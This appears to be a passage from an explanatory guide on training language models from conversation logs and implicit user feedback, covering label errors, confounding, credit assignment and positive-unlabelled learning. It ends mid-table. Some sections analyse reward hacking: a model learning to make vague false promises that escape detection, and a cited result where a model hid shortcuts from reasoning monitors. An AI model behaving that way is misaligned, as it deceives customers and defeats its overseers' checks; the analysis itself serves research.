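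The people who praised models to encourage a jailbreak were part of a wider pattern. Liu and colleagues used their detector to pick 1,000 requests from each log whose answers drew praise, and compared them with requests whose answers drew criticism and with random requests. In both logs, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic, and the examples the researchers read suggested that users often praised the model for not refusing an improper request. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because only 26% of the messages that the detector labelled as praise in the hand-labelled conversations were actually praise. But these errors would probably make a real difference look smaller, and would be unlikely to create a false one.

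Refusals don't explain the criticism. They made up less than 3% of answers and were about as common among the answers users praised as among those they criticised.

### Whether this feedback is worth training on

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) makes the most optimistic case for this kind of data. One author read the first 300 conversations of more than one turn in LMSYS-Chat-1M and, after excluding offensive and non-English ones, found 101 pieces of feedback, only 9 of them positive, in 77 conversations. Mixtral, an open language model, then flagged 134 passages in the same conversations, 58 of them correctly.

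Some of Mixtral's errors were debatable. After a chatbot explained how it worked, a user asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral classified this as a sign that the answer had left something out, while the human reader classified it as a new question. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran Mixtral on the rest of the log anyway and collected about 174,000 pieces of feedback.

They then trained Mistral-7B, a small model that had not yet learned to hold a conversation, on about 8,400 answers that users had apparently praised. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original's in 78% of comparisons, and a human annotator did in 77%. But when the researchers trained the same model on an equal number of random chats instead, GPT-4 still preferred its answers in 75% of comparisons. As at eBay, most of the improvement came from seeing relevant examples, whatever users had thought of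 them. Using praised answers instead of random chats raised the preference rate by 3 percentage points when GPT-4 was the judge, and by 4 and 6 points when two other models were.

Liu and colleagues tried to get more out of the criticism by using its content. When a user complained about an answer, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new one that took the complaint into account. The researchers then trained two small models to give the new answer to the user's original request. For comparison, they trained the same models on answers GPT-4o-mini wrote to random requests without any feedback. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written for the test, and WildBench, which has longer, harder requests from real users. GPT-4 scored both tests.

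| Log and model | MT-Bench, random requests | MT-Bench, using complaints | WildBench, random requests | WildBench, using complaints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, Vicuna-7B | 6.37 | 6.68 | 28.9 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, Mistral-7B | 6.02 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna-7B | 6.19 | 6.86 | 28.7 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral-7B | 5.96 | 6.32 | 56.2 | 31.8 |

Training on complaints raised scores in three of the four comparisons on MT-Bench but lowered them in all four on WildBench. Vicuna-7B scored below its pre-training 26.0 on WildBench. A simpler method, which rewarded praised answers and penalised criticised ones, also gave mixed results. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained on complaints learns to guess at unspoken wishes, which may improve its answers to vague questions but worsen its answers to precise ones.

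In September 2026, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend replied in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, arguing that the fault lies in how researchers judge the results. They took good answers to 500 hard questions and planted errors in them. In one example, they removed the condition from an instruction to delete inactive users from a database, so that it would delete every user. Two models then tried to improve each faulty answer, with or without simulated feedback explaining the error. The researchers also tested both models on 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

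| Share of problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B (a much smaller model) | 43% | 78% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged which of the two revisions was better without seeing the feedback. When only the revision made with feedback had fixed a real complaint, the judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time if Gemini 3 Flash had written both, and 54% of the time if Qwen3-8B had. The judge seemed to favour improvements in style over corrections of substance.

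Both groups agree that feedback is common, mostly critical and hard for software to find. They disagree about why answers that use a complaint so often lose to answers that don't. Liu and colleagues conclude that the complaint doesn't reliably produce a better answer, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that it does and that the judges miss the improvement.

Liu and colleagues' own comparisons give each side some support. They used a reward model to compare answers written using the complaint with answers written from scratch. On the LMSYS-Chat-1M requests, the model preferred the answers that used the complaint only 19% of the time when its input left out the complaint, and 48% when its input included it. So a judge without information about what the user wanted does undervalue these answers, but even with the complaint, the reward model rated them no better than answers written from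 scratch.

The design of the 2026 experiments also favours feedback, because a revision counted as a fix if it addressed the complaint, and only one of the two versions was produced with access to that complaint. On real complaints, the automatic judgements of what counted as a fix agreed poorly with a human check (kappa 0.24). Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the result to carry over to training, but they didn't train a model on the feedback. They also describe the idea that feedback contains something models lack as speculation.

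Much of the conflict may be explained by one detail of their method, which is that they used only the complaints that would apply to anyone who asked the same question (47.9% of those they found). If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the next person who asks for pasta may want something else. Liu and colleagues didn't remove such complaints, so their models may have learned some users' personal wishes as general rules. That would hurt their results most on precise requests like those in WildBench. Training on the filtered complaints, and then checking whether real users still make them, would be a better test than either group has run. Until someone does this, the support desk has good reason to read complaints to find faults, but less reason to use them directly as training labels.

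### Checking a sample by hand

The desk can measure the errors in its own labels by checking a random sample of 200 chats in each of its two styles. Two people label every chat without seeing the program's label or each other's, and a third person decides where they disagree. If the two people's agreement, measured by kappa, is low, the instructions are probably too vague, and the desk should rewrite them before attributing the errors to the program.

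Each reader should label some chats twice, to check that their labels are consistent. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2021) report that removing inconsistent raters made ratings of translations more reliable. They also warn against assuming that people find it easier to compare two answers than to rate one. After filtering, agreement was 0.51 for five-point ratings and 0.39 for comparisons, on a scale similar to kappa.

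In the invented example, the check gives these results:

| | Style A | Style B | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chats checked | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Real successes | 140 | 120 | 260 |
| Successes the program missed | 14 | 12 | 26 |
| Real failures | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Failures the program counted as successes | 6 | 32 | 38 |
| Wrong labels | 10% | 22% | 16% |

The share of failures that the program wrongly labels as successes is four times as large for style B as for style A, but the overall error rate of 16% doesn't show this. The desk therefore has to measure errors separately for each behaviour it wants to compare. If one style is rare, a simple random sample will contain too few examples of it, so the desk should draw extra chats in that style.

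With these error rates, the desk can correct the success rates in the log. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the standard formula, which in the terms used here is

true rate = (rate in the log − share of failures marked as successes) / J.

This correctly gives (0.66 − 0.10)/0.80, or 70%, for style A and (0.70 − 0.40)/0.50, or 60%, for style B. If the desk instead uses the overall error rates for both styles, it gets 62% for style A and 68% for style B, which widens style B's false lead from 4 points to 6.

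*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports the same effect in real data. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but a language model grading the answers scored Gemma 12.7 points lower. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points. Using separate error rates for each model removed most of the bias, but the corrected difference could then have been anywhere from −64 to +53 points. The range was so wide because the correction divides by J, which was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, and dividing by such a small number magnifies sampling errors. When J is that low, the desk needs a better label, because no correction will make the existing one reliable.

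A correction also fixes only the averages. The desk would know that about 40% of style B's failures are mislabelled, but not which ones, and a model trains on individual chats. It is better to change the rule that causes the error, in this case by no longer counting thanks as success.

Both readers can still be wrong about what happened after the chat ended, so the desk should also compare its labels with the seven-day label and the follow-up survey, separately for each style and each agent.

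Developers should repeat the whole check when a new model starts writing the replies. In one study covered by Gupta and Joshi, an automatic checker rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% once a stronger model wrote them.

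## Working out which behaviour produced the outcome

Suppose the invented support desk has corrected its labels, so that every chat marked as a success ended with a working printer. The labels still don't show whether the outcome depended on what the agent did. Some problems are so easy that any reply solves them, and some printers start working again on their own. Even when an agent did solve the problem, the label applies to the whole chat, though only one or two of its twenty messages may have helped.

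The desk therefore faces both confounding and credit assignment. Confounding occurs when a third factor, such as how hard the case was, affects both the behaviour and the outcome. Credit assignment is the task of dividing credit for one outcome among the many actions that came before it.

### Easy chats and hard chats

In another invented example, agents use two new styles of reply. In style A, the agent sends the standard fix from the manual straight away. In style B, the agent first asks several questions about the fault. Agents mostly use style A when a problem looks simple and style B when it doesn't.

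| | Style A | Style B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy chats | 720 of 800 resolved (90%) | 184 of 200 resolved (92%) |
| Hard chats | 80 of 200 resolved (40%) | 400 of 800 resolved (50%) |
| All chats | 800 of 1,000 resolved (80%) | 584 of 1,000 resolved (58.4%) |

Style A looks far better overall because most of its chats were easy, but style B does better on both easy and hard chats. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

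Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, show how to split such a gap into the effect of the behaviour and the effect of the cases. If agents had used style B on style A's 1,000 chats, they would have resolved 92% of the 800 easy ones and 50% of the 200 hard ones, or 83.6% in all. The gap of 21.6 points is then

80 − 58.4 = (80 − 83.6) + (83.6 − 58.4) = −3.6 + 25.2.

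On the same chats, style A does 3.6 points worse than style B. Its easier chats are worth 25.2 points, which hides this completely.

The desk can correct for difficulty by comparing the styles on the same mix of chats. If half the chats were easy and half hard, style A would resolve 65% and style B 71%. The evidence for style B comes mainly from the hard chats, since its 2-point lead on the easy ones could well be chance with this many chats.

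A model trained to imitate the resolved chats wouldn't make this correction. Agents used style A in 720 of the 904 easy chats they resolved, so the model would learn to use style A on about 80% of easy problems. It would be copying how often the agents used each style, and the slightly better results of style B would hardly affect it. A reward model that reads the conversation could learn that style B works better, but only if the text shows how hard the problem is, and often it doesn't. For example, "My printer won't print" can mean an empty paper tray or a dead circuit board.

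The desk also has to judge difficulty by what was known before the agent's first reply. Suppose it counts every chat of more than 30 messages as hard. Style B's questions make chats longer, so some of its easy chats would end up in the hard group, where their high success rate would make style B look better than it is. Using the customer's mood at the end of the chat would cause the same problem, because it also depends partly on the agent's behaviour.

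Language models can learn false connections from confounded data. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) gives the example of training a model on readers' reactions to stop it from producing hate speech. Some hateful texts may have good outcomes in the data, perhaps because their readers were the people least likely to object. The model may then keep producing similar texts.

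Choosing a different training method doesn't reliably prevent this. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three common methods on artificial tasks, including maths problems and questions about documents. The researchers set the strength of a misleading pattern in the training data at 10% or 90%. Models often, but not always, did worse with the stronger pattern, and no method was best on every task.

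*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports more success in a special case. Fine-tuning a coding model on insecure code had made it give misaligned answers to unrelated general questions. The paper's method finds such incidental patterns without anyone labelling them, and stops the model from relying on them during training. It removed all the misaligned answers while keeping 98% of the performance on the coding task. But bad answers to general questions are easy to separate from coding skill. The difficulty of a printer fault is harder to separate from the outcome, so the desk needs to know how hard its cases were.

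### One label for forty messages

In a chat of forty messages, about twenty come from the agent. The simplest way to train on the outcome label is to give all twenty the same credit. If the chat was resolved, the model then learns as much from "Let me check that for you" as from the instruction that fixed the printer.

With enough chats, some of these errors cancel out. "Let me check that for you" appears in failed chats too, so on average it gets little credit. But some messages appear mainly because a chat is already going well. Zhang and colleagues give the example of "you're welcome", which agents write after a client thanks them. It is strongly associated with success, but writing it more often would not improve outcomes.

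A finer method is to estimate the chance of success just before and just after each of the agent's messages, and to credit the message with the difference:

credit = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the estimated chance of success given the conversation so far, s, and Q(s, a) is the chance once the agent has sent message a. In reinforcement learning this difference is known as the advantage. The estimates come from a model trained on the labelled log. For one invented chat, they might look like this:

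| Agent's message | Chance before | Chance after | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks which light is blinking | 60% | 70% | +10 points |
| Gives instructions for the wrong printer | 75% | 50% | −25 points |
| Gives the right instructions | 45% | 85% | +40 points |
| "Glad that's sorted!" | 95% | 95% | 0 |

The estimated chance of a good outcome also changes between the agent's messages, because the customer's replies add information. When the customer reports that the printer works, the estimate rises from 85% to 95%, but the agent gets no extra credit for that increase.

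These credits depend on the estimates, which will be confounded if the log is. If agents ask about the blinking light mainly when a customer seems good with machines, the estimated chance will jump after that question even if the question is useless. The differences between two estimates are also small compared with their errors, so the desk should average the credit for one kind of message over many chats before acting on it.

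Outcomes are easier to attribute when they follow a single decision. Cursor's Tab model is rewarded for one suggestion, and the sales model that Manzoor and colleagues trained only had to decide whether to stay on the line. A support desk could do something similar by recording whether each instruction worked when the customer tried it, as well as how the chat ended.

### The support-desk study

The best-documented success in training AI on records of human conversations comes from a software firm that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied. The firm's agents answer technical questions from small businesses. A supplier built them an assistant by fine-tuning a GPT model on chats between customers and agents. Each chat had labels for outcomes such as whether the agent resolved the problem and how long it took, and the supplier also flagged the chats of agents whom the firm considered top performers.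 During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and the agent could use, edit or ignore them.

The study covers 5,172 agents and 3 million chats. Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 problems an hour, almost 50% more than the 1.7 resolved by agents who never received it. Part of that gap existed beforehand, because the agents who received the assistant had already been resolving 2.0 an hour. The researchers therefore compared each agent with their own earlier record, allowing for growing experience and for changes that affected everyone in a given month. This comparison showed a gain of 0.30 problems an hour, or 15%.

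Most of this gain came from speed. The average chat length fell by 3.7 minutes from 43 minutes, and agents handled more chats per hour. The share of problems they resolved rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, a change that could be due to chance, and customer satisfaction scores hardly changed. Customers became more polite, and they asked for a manager almost 25% less often.

With the assistant, less skilled and less experienced agents resolved about 30% more problems an hour. Those in the least skilled fifth gained the most, at 36%. Agents two months into the job who used the assistant did as well as agents without it who had been there for more than six months. The most skilled fifth didn't become more productive, and their resolution rates and satisfaction scores fell slightly. The researchers suggest that the assistant's recommendations may have distracted these agents, or given them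 an easy alternative to writing a better reply themselves.

This pattern fits the idea that the assistant passed on what the best agents do. Less skilled agents also began to write more like highly skilled ones. After a few months with the assistant, agents worked faster than they had before using it, even during software outages, when it gave no suggestions. Both findings are tentative, because a change in topics could also have changed the wording of chats, and outages were too rare to estimate speed during them precisely.

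The firm's log was easier to learn from than most because chats went to whichever agent was free. The top performers therefore couldn't owe their results to picking easy customers, although agents on different shifts may have met different kinds of customers. As well as using outcomes, the supplier trained the model to prefer replies that showed empathy and offered suitable technical documents, and to avoid unprofessional language. The assistant made no suggestion when it had too little data about a situation, and the agents followed only 38% of its suggestions on average, so they could keep many bad ones from reaching customers.

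It is much less clear which suggestions helped. The assistant had learned that phrases like "Happy to help you get this fixed asap" were associated with good outcomes. A cheerful opening might calm a customer, or it might just be how good agents write. Agents who followed the most suggestions in their first month gained close to 25%, compared with 10% for those who followed the fewest. But this doesn't prove following more suggestions helps, because the agents who stood to benefit most may have chosen to follow more.

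The size of the overall gain is also uncertain. Managers decided who would get the assistant first, and they may have favoured stronger or weaker agents. When the researchers used the date an agent's whole team began to receive it, rather than the agent's own start date, the estimated gain was 0.55 problems an hour. Other standard ways of analysing the rollout gave between 0.22 and 0.58. There was also a randomised pilot with about 50 agents in August 2020, but the researchers couldn't identify its control group, so they compared the 22 agents who received the assistant with other agents who didn't yet have it. They found a gain of 0.20 problems an hour.

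Some of the firm's subcontractors didn't consistently record call quality, so the main estimates of problems resolved use 12,295 monthly records of individual agents, compared with 21,839 for chat length. An algorithm calculated the resolution score using the text of chats and customers' later contact with the firm, but the researchers had only a monthly average for each agent. That average doesn't show which chats went well or which messages helped.

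The assistant dates from 2020 and 2021, and it advised people who could overrule it. A current model that answers customers directly may be far more capable, but nobody checks each reply before it goes out. The assistant's success could also weaken its training data over time. The best agents followed more suggestions over the months, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. If they stop working out their own solutions, later versions of the model will have fewer new ones to learn from. The researchers found no decline during the study, since agents who joined later gained about as much in their first month as those who joined early.

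These results measure the effect of giving agents the whole tool. The study didn't compare the tool with an assistant trained on the same number of randomly chosen chats, so we can't tell from it how much the outcome labels or the top-performer flags contributed. At eBay, and in the experiment on praised answers from LMSYS-Chat-1M, random examples did nearly as well as those selected using user feedback. The same could be true here. To find out, the firm would have to train one assistant with the labels and one without, and assign agents to them at random.

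### Therapy transcripts and symptom scores

Therapy services can offer a better outcome measure than a box marked "resolved", because some patients fill in the same symptom questionnaires before every session. Ewbank, Cummins and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Association Between Psychotherapy Content and Clinical Outcomes Using Deep Learning* (2019), used records from Ieso, a British company that provides cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) through typed conversations with a therapist. Most or all of the researchers worked there. They started with 90,934 session transcripts from 17,572 patients and included 14,899 patients in the final analysis.

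A research psychologist labelled what therapists were doing in 290 of the transcripts. The researchers trained a model on these labels and used it to sort everything the therapists wrote into 24 categories, such as praise, setting an agenda or reviewing homework. They then tested which categories were associated with a reliable improvement in depression and anxiety scores, which 63.4% of patients achieved.

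Gratzer, in *From the Editor*, a psychiatrist's summary of the study, lists eight categories that went with improvement. The results appear as odds ratios. Praise has an odds ratio of 1.21, so one unit more of it on the study's scale went with 21% higher odds of improving. For a patient with a 63.4% chance, that would mean about 68%. Five of the eight are enough to show how hard it is to interpret such results:

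| What the therapist did more of | Odds ratio | Another possible explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Praise | 1.21 | A patient who is getting better gives the therapist more to praise |
| Planning for the future | 1.12 | Therapists plan ahead when treatment has worked |
| Discussing changes the patient has noticed | 1.11 | A patient has to change before there is much to discuss |
| Methods for changing thoughts and behaviour | 1.11 | Very unwell patients may be unable to do the exercises |
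| Reviewing homework | 1.04 | Patients who do their homework may be more motivated |

Change methods are the core of CBT. They include teaching coping skills and helping patients question automatic thoughts, as the American Psychiatric Association's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Psychotherapy Outcomes* explains. They are more likely than praise to be a cause of the outcome, because there are independent reasons to expect them to work, but the transcripts alone don't separate the effects of change methods from those of praise.

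Talk unrelated to therapy was associated with less improvement and less engagement. It may waste time the patient needs. But a patient may also keep changing the subject because they find the treatment painful, or a therapist may chat to keep a struggling patient from leaving. In either of those cases, cutting the small talk wouldn't necessarily help.

Ewbank and colleagues acknowledge that patient factors outside their analysis probably affected the outcomes, and that they had no long-term results. They also couldn't tell whether a therapist had used a technique appropriately. This is a serious problem for training a model on such findings, because a model rewarded for praise would learn to praise patients whether or not they deserved it. That is similar to the flattery OpenAI had to remove from ChatGPT.

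Larger studies of the same kind of transcript have found more associations but have not established what causes the outcomes. *Understanding the relationship between patient language and outcomes* (2020) applied a similar method to text written by about 34,000 patients. Patients were more likely to improve if they talked about moving towards change, and less likely if they talked about moving away from it. A patient's words are at least partly a sign of how the treatment is going, so these associations are even weaker evidence about what a therapist should do.

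Hitchcock, Funk and colleagues (2024), in *A deep learning quantification of patient specificity*, analysed 353,614 Ieso sessions with 65,030 patients. They expected patients to do better if they described particular events, such as last night's argument, rather than making general statements about their lives. Their analysis controlled for the therapist, the diagnosis, the patient's medication and symptoms at the start, and several other factors. More specific answers were associated with lower depression scores at the end of treatment when patients were working on core therapy tasks, setting the agenda, reviewing homework or discussing changes. All the effects were very small. Hitchcock and colleagues say they can't infer causes from these data, and that better therapy might produce both the specific answers and the improvement.

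When therapists were checking the risk of suicide, the association reversed, with more specific answers going with worse symptoms at the end, probably because patients in greater danger have more to describe. A model trained to produce whatever precedes good symptom scores could learn to ask about suicide in a way that draws vague answers. Its predicted outcomes would improve, but it would miss the patients who most needed help.

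In *Outcomes in Mental Health Counseling From Conversational Content With Transformer-Based Machine Learning*, Imel, Tanana and colleagues (2024) studied text counselling at Talkspace from 2014 to 2019. Fierce Healthcare reports that the data included more than 160,000 sessions and 20 million messages. The study aimed to assess human counsellors and give them better tools, and did not test a replacement for them. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, a recent study of 1,573 sessions, says that the effects of particular therapist behaviours on patients are still often poorly understood.

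### Comparing like with like

Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem with records from the helpline Crisis Text Line. They studied 4,861 volunteer counsellors, each with at least 80 conversations, and measured success by whether texters rated the conversation as helpful and whether it reached a proper close. Both measures depended on when people texted. Between midnight and 6 a.m., 75% of conversations reached a proper close, compared with 68% between noon and 6 p.m. A counsellor who mostly worked nights would therefore look better than one who mostly worked afternoons.

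Counsellors choose their shifts, but the helpline assigns texters to them at random within a shift. The researchers compared only counsellors who worked at the same time, for example on Wednesdays between midnight and 6 a.m. in the same three months. Within such a group, no counsellor systematically gets easier texters. Comparing counsellors this way is better than matching conversations by topic because it also balances things nobody recorded, such as the texter's state of mind.

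Counsellors still react to the people they talk to, so a grateful texter can prompt a counsellor to write "you're welcome". The researchers therefore divided each counsellor's conversations into two sets, and measured the counsellor's habits in one and the outcomes in the other. A texter's gratitude in the first set can't affect what happens to different people in the second. Estimates made without these precautions often exaggerated the link between behaviour and outcome.

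This approach requires many separate conversations for each counsellor or support worker, so it suits a helpline or support desk much better than therapy, where a therapist sees the same patient for weeks. It can show that counsellors with a certain habit get better results, which helps a service decide who should take more conversations. It doesn't show a developer whether the habit causes those results, because the habit may be a sign of something else those counsellors do well. For example, if positive counsellors get better results because they also read messages more carefully, training a model to sound positive would copy their tone but not their careful reading.

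With its existing log, the invented desk can compare agents within the same shift, and styles A and B within the same level of difficulty. It can also compare chats in which the same agent used different styles, which removes differences in skill between agents. The customers may still differ, because the agent had a reason for changing style, so the desk should still separate easy chats from hard ones. Assigning new chats to agents at random would make future comparisons between agents fair, but to learn about a particular behaviour, the desk has to randomise the behaviour itself.

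A support desk could run a small experiment to test whether asking a particular question helps. When a customer reports a fault, the software decides at random, with even odds, whether to remind the agent to ask which light is blinking before suggesting a fix. Agents may ignore the reminder, so the desk should compare all the chats with a reminder with all the chats without one. Comparing chats by whether the agent asked would mix the effect of the question with the agents' own judgement about when it is worth asking.

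Suppose agents ask the question in 60% of chats with the reminder and 20% of chats without it, and the success rate is 4 percentage points higher with the reminder. The reminder changed what agents did in 40% of chats, so the question raised the success rate in those chats by 4/0.4, or 10 points. This assumes that the reminder had no other effect, such as making agents more careful in general.

Agents who ignore the reminder make the test much slower. By the earlier rule of thumb, 4/d² chats per group, the desk needs 2,500 chats with the reminder and 2,500 without to detect a difference of 4 points. At about 3,500 chats a year, that would take nearly a year and a half. If every agent followed the reminder and nobody asked the question without it, the difference would be the full 10 points, and the desk would need only 800 chats in total, or less than three months' worth.

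The agents may also learn from the reminders and start asking the question in chats without them, as the agents in the software firm's study seem to have done when their assistant was down. The two groups of chats would then become more alike, and the experiment would underestimate the effect. The desk can check for this by counting each week how often agents ask the question without a reminder.

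With so few chats, the desk can test only a handful of behaviours a year. It should use the log to choose them, starting with common behaviours that still go with better results when it compares similar chats. Style B's questions on hard chats are a good candidate because they are harmless, agents already know how to ask them, and their 10-point lead is too large to dismiss as chance.

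## Separating good behaviour from behaviour that went unpunished

The invented support desk might find, after a careful experiment, that telling customers "your refund will arrive by Friday" leads them to close the chat satisfied, but the promise can still be false. A customer who believes it has no reason to complain that day, and she may not bother to write again when Friday passes without a refund. The log then contains a bad reply with a good label. Such behaviour is unpunished, meaning that it drew no complaint or penalty, so it looks acceptable to a learner.

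### What a missing complaint shows

A penalty appears in the log only if an agent did something wrong, somebody noticed, and that person acted on it. A chat without a complaint may therefore contain an honest reply, a false one that nobody noticed, or a false one that the customer noticed but did not complain about.

In a new invented example, which ignores permission, 500 of the desk's 10,000 chats contain a false promise. The customer finds out in 200 of those chats and complains in 100, so the desk catches 20% of its false promises.

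The desk could clean the log by deleting those 100 chats. That leaves 400 false promises in 9,900 chats, or 4.0%, which is hardly better than the original 5%. The desk also wants its model to learn from successes, so it keeps only the chats marked "resolved". But customers like hearing false promises, and 90% of the chats that contain them are marked "resolved", compared with 60% of the honest ones.

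| Chats the desk keeps | False promises | Honest chats | Share with a false promise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole log | 500 | 9,500 | 5.0% |
| All except the caught ones | 400 | 9,500 | 4.0% |
| Resolved chats only | 450 | 5,700 | 7.3% |
| Resolved chats except the caught ones | 360 | 5,700 | 5.9% |

After both steps, the cleaned data contain a larger share of false promises than the raw log. Deleting the caught chats lowered that share, but selecting for success raised it by more. The desk would have to catch a third of all false promises to bring the share back to 5%.

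The average also does not show whether the false promises are concentrated in one subject. If all 500 occur in the 2,000 chats about late refunds, the cleaned data contain 360 false promises and 900 honest chats on that subject. A model that imitates these chats would make a false promise to more than a quarter of the customers who ask about a late refund.

### When a false promise pays

A model trained to maximise a reward can go further than one that imitates. If a resolved chat earns 1 and any other chat earns 0, an honest reply earns 0.6 on average and a false promise earns 0.9, a gain of 0.3. The desk can subtract a penalty, P, each time it catches a false promise. With a 20% chance of being caught, honesty pays better only if

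0.3 − 0.2P < 0, which means P > 1.5.

In general, the penalty has to exceed the gain divided by the chance of being caught. Scoring every caught chat as a failure isn't enough, because a false promise would still earn 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

A larger penalty deters all false promises only if they are about equally easy to catch. Suppose half are blatant ("The money will be in your account at noon") and half are vague ("That should be sorted shortly"). The desk catches 90 of the 250 blatant ones (36%) and 10 of the 250 vague ones (4%). With a penalty of 2, a blatant promise changes the expected reward by 0.3 − 0.72, or −0.42, and a vague one by 0.3 − 0.08, or +0.22. The model would learn to replace blatant promises with vague ones. Complaints would fall, and the desk would probably conclude that the penalty had worked.

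Deterring the vague promises takes a penalty above 7.5, which also falls on some honest promises. If 2% of customers wrongly complain about an honest promise, each honest promise loses 0.15 on average, a quarter of what it earns. The model may then learn never to tell anyone when a refund will arrive.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes a related result from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run that put pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts far less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

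### Positive-unlabelled learning

The desk knows that 100 chats contain a false promise and knows nothing about the other 9,900. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, survey methods for data of this kind. In positive-unlabelled learning, only some members of the class of interest are labelled, so the unlabelled cases are a mixture of members and non-members. "Positive" means belonging to that class, which here is chats that contain a false promise. Medical records are a typical example. They list diagnosed diseases, but a patient with no diagnosis of diabetes may still have it.

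Many developers treat unlabelled examples as negative so they can use ordinary training methods. Bekker and Davis call this the most naive assumption and say it obviously doesn't hold. The desk makes the same assumption when it treats chats without complaints as good examples.

The simplest correction relies on the label frequency, c, which is the share of positive cases that get a label. At the desk, c is 100/500, or 20%. If every false promise is equally likely to be caught, then

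chance of a false promise = chance of a caught false promise / c.

The desk can train a classifier to predict which chats lead to a caught false promise. For late refunds, the classifier should predict 5%, since the desk caught 100 false promises in 2,000 chats. Dividing by 0.2, the share of false promises the desk catches, gives 25%, the true rate of false promises.

However, the desk doesn't know c and, as with the satisfaction ratings, can't work it out from the log alone. The 100 caught promises could be 80% of 125 or 5% of 2,000.

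Dividing by one number also requires the caught promises to be a random sample of all false promises, an assumption known as "selected completely at random". This assumption often fails. *PU classification under Non-SCAR* (2026) points out that in customer behaviour data, very active users are more likely to receive a label. A support desk would similarly catch more of the false promises made to customers who write every week. As with permission, the desk can correct for this if the chance of being caught depends only on things it has recorded. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption for Learning from Positive* (2018) distinguishes this from a harder situation, in which the chance of a label depends on how likely the case is to be positive, even among cases with the same recorded features.

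False promises are probably close to the harder case, since people catch the obvious ones. Bekker and Davis describe a similar pattern in medicine, where diseases with fewer symptoms are harder to diagnose. A classifier trained on the 100 caught chats would mainly learn to recognise obvious false promises.

*Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk, 2024) describes a test for this problem. The test generates artificial labels that follow the random pattern and compares the real labels with them. The result can show the desk that it shouldn't divide by a single rate, but not how many false promises it has missed.

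The desk may also be able to find some chats that are safe to imitate. Using a method in Bekker and Davis's survey, it would hide, say, 15 of its 100 caught chats as "spies" among the 9,900 others and train a classifier to separate the remaining 85 from that mixture. The spies show what score a false promise gets when it has no label. Any chat that scores lower than all the spies is probably honest. But the spies are caught chats, so most are blatant. A vague promise could score lower than all of them and be mistaken for a good example.

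### ImplicitRM

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, by Wang and colleagues, adapts positive-unlabelled learning to chatbots. The method, ImplicitRM, trains a reward model on signals such as copying. It treats a copy, Y, as the product of the user's true preference, Y\*, and a variable, T, for whether the user would act on a liked answer:

Y = Y\* × T.

A copy requires both, so every exchange belongs to one of four groups, and the log identifies only one of them.

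| Did the user like the answer? | Would the user act on a liked answer? | What the log shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | A copy |
| No | Yes | Nothing |
| Yes | No | Nothing |
| No | No | Nothing |

ImplicitRM trains two estimators, which are small neural networks on top of the same language model. Both read the prompt and the answer. One estimates p, the probability that the user liked the answer, and the other estimates t, the probability that the user would act. If the user copied the answer, the group is certain. If not, the method divides the exchange among the other three groups in proportion to their probabilities:

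- liked it but didn't act: p(1 − t)/(1 − pt)
- disliked it and would have acted on a liked answer: (1 − p)t/(1 − pt)
- disliked it and wouldn't have acted anyway: (1 − p)(1 − t)/(1 − pt)

For example, if p is 0.7 and t is 0.2, the three probabilities are about 65%, 7% and 28%. The method then trains the first estimator as though the uncopied answer were 65% liked and 35% disliked, whereas a simpler method would count it as disliked. It trains the second estimator in the same way on whether the user would act. The method then recalculates the group probabilities from the new estimates and repeats the process. At the end, the first estimator serves as the reward model.

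Wang and colleagues prove that this training objective is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the objective based on users' true preferences. The proof requires the estimated group probabilities to equal the true ones, which assumes much of what the method is meant to estimate. The number of copies isn't enough to determine these probabilities, because 14% of users will copy an answer if 70% like it and 20% of those act on it, or if 20% like it and 70% of those act on it.

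The researchers tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets in which people or AI models had rated answers. They scored each reward model by how much of the variation in the true ratings it explained, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Dataset | Counting silence as dislike | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
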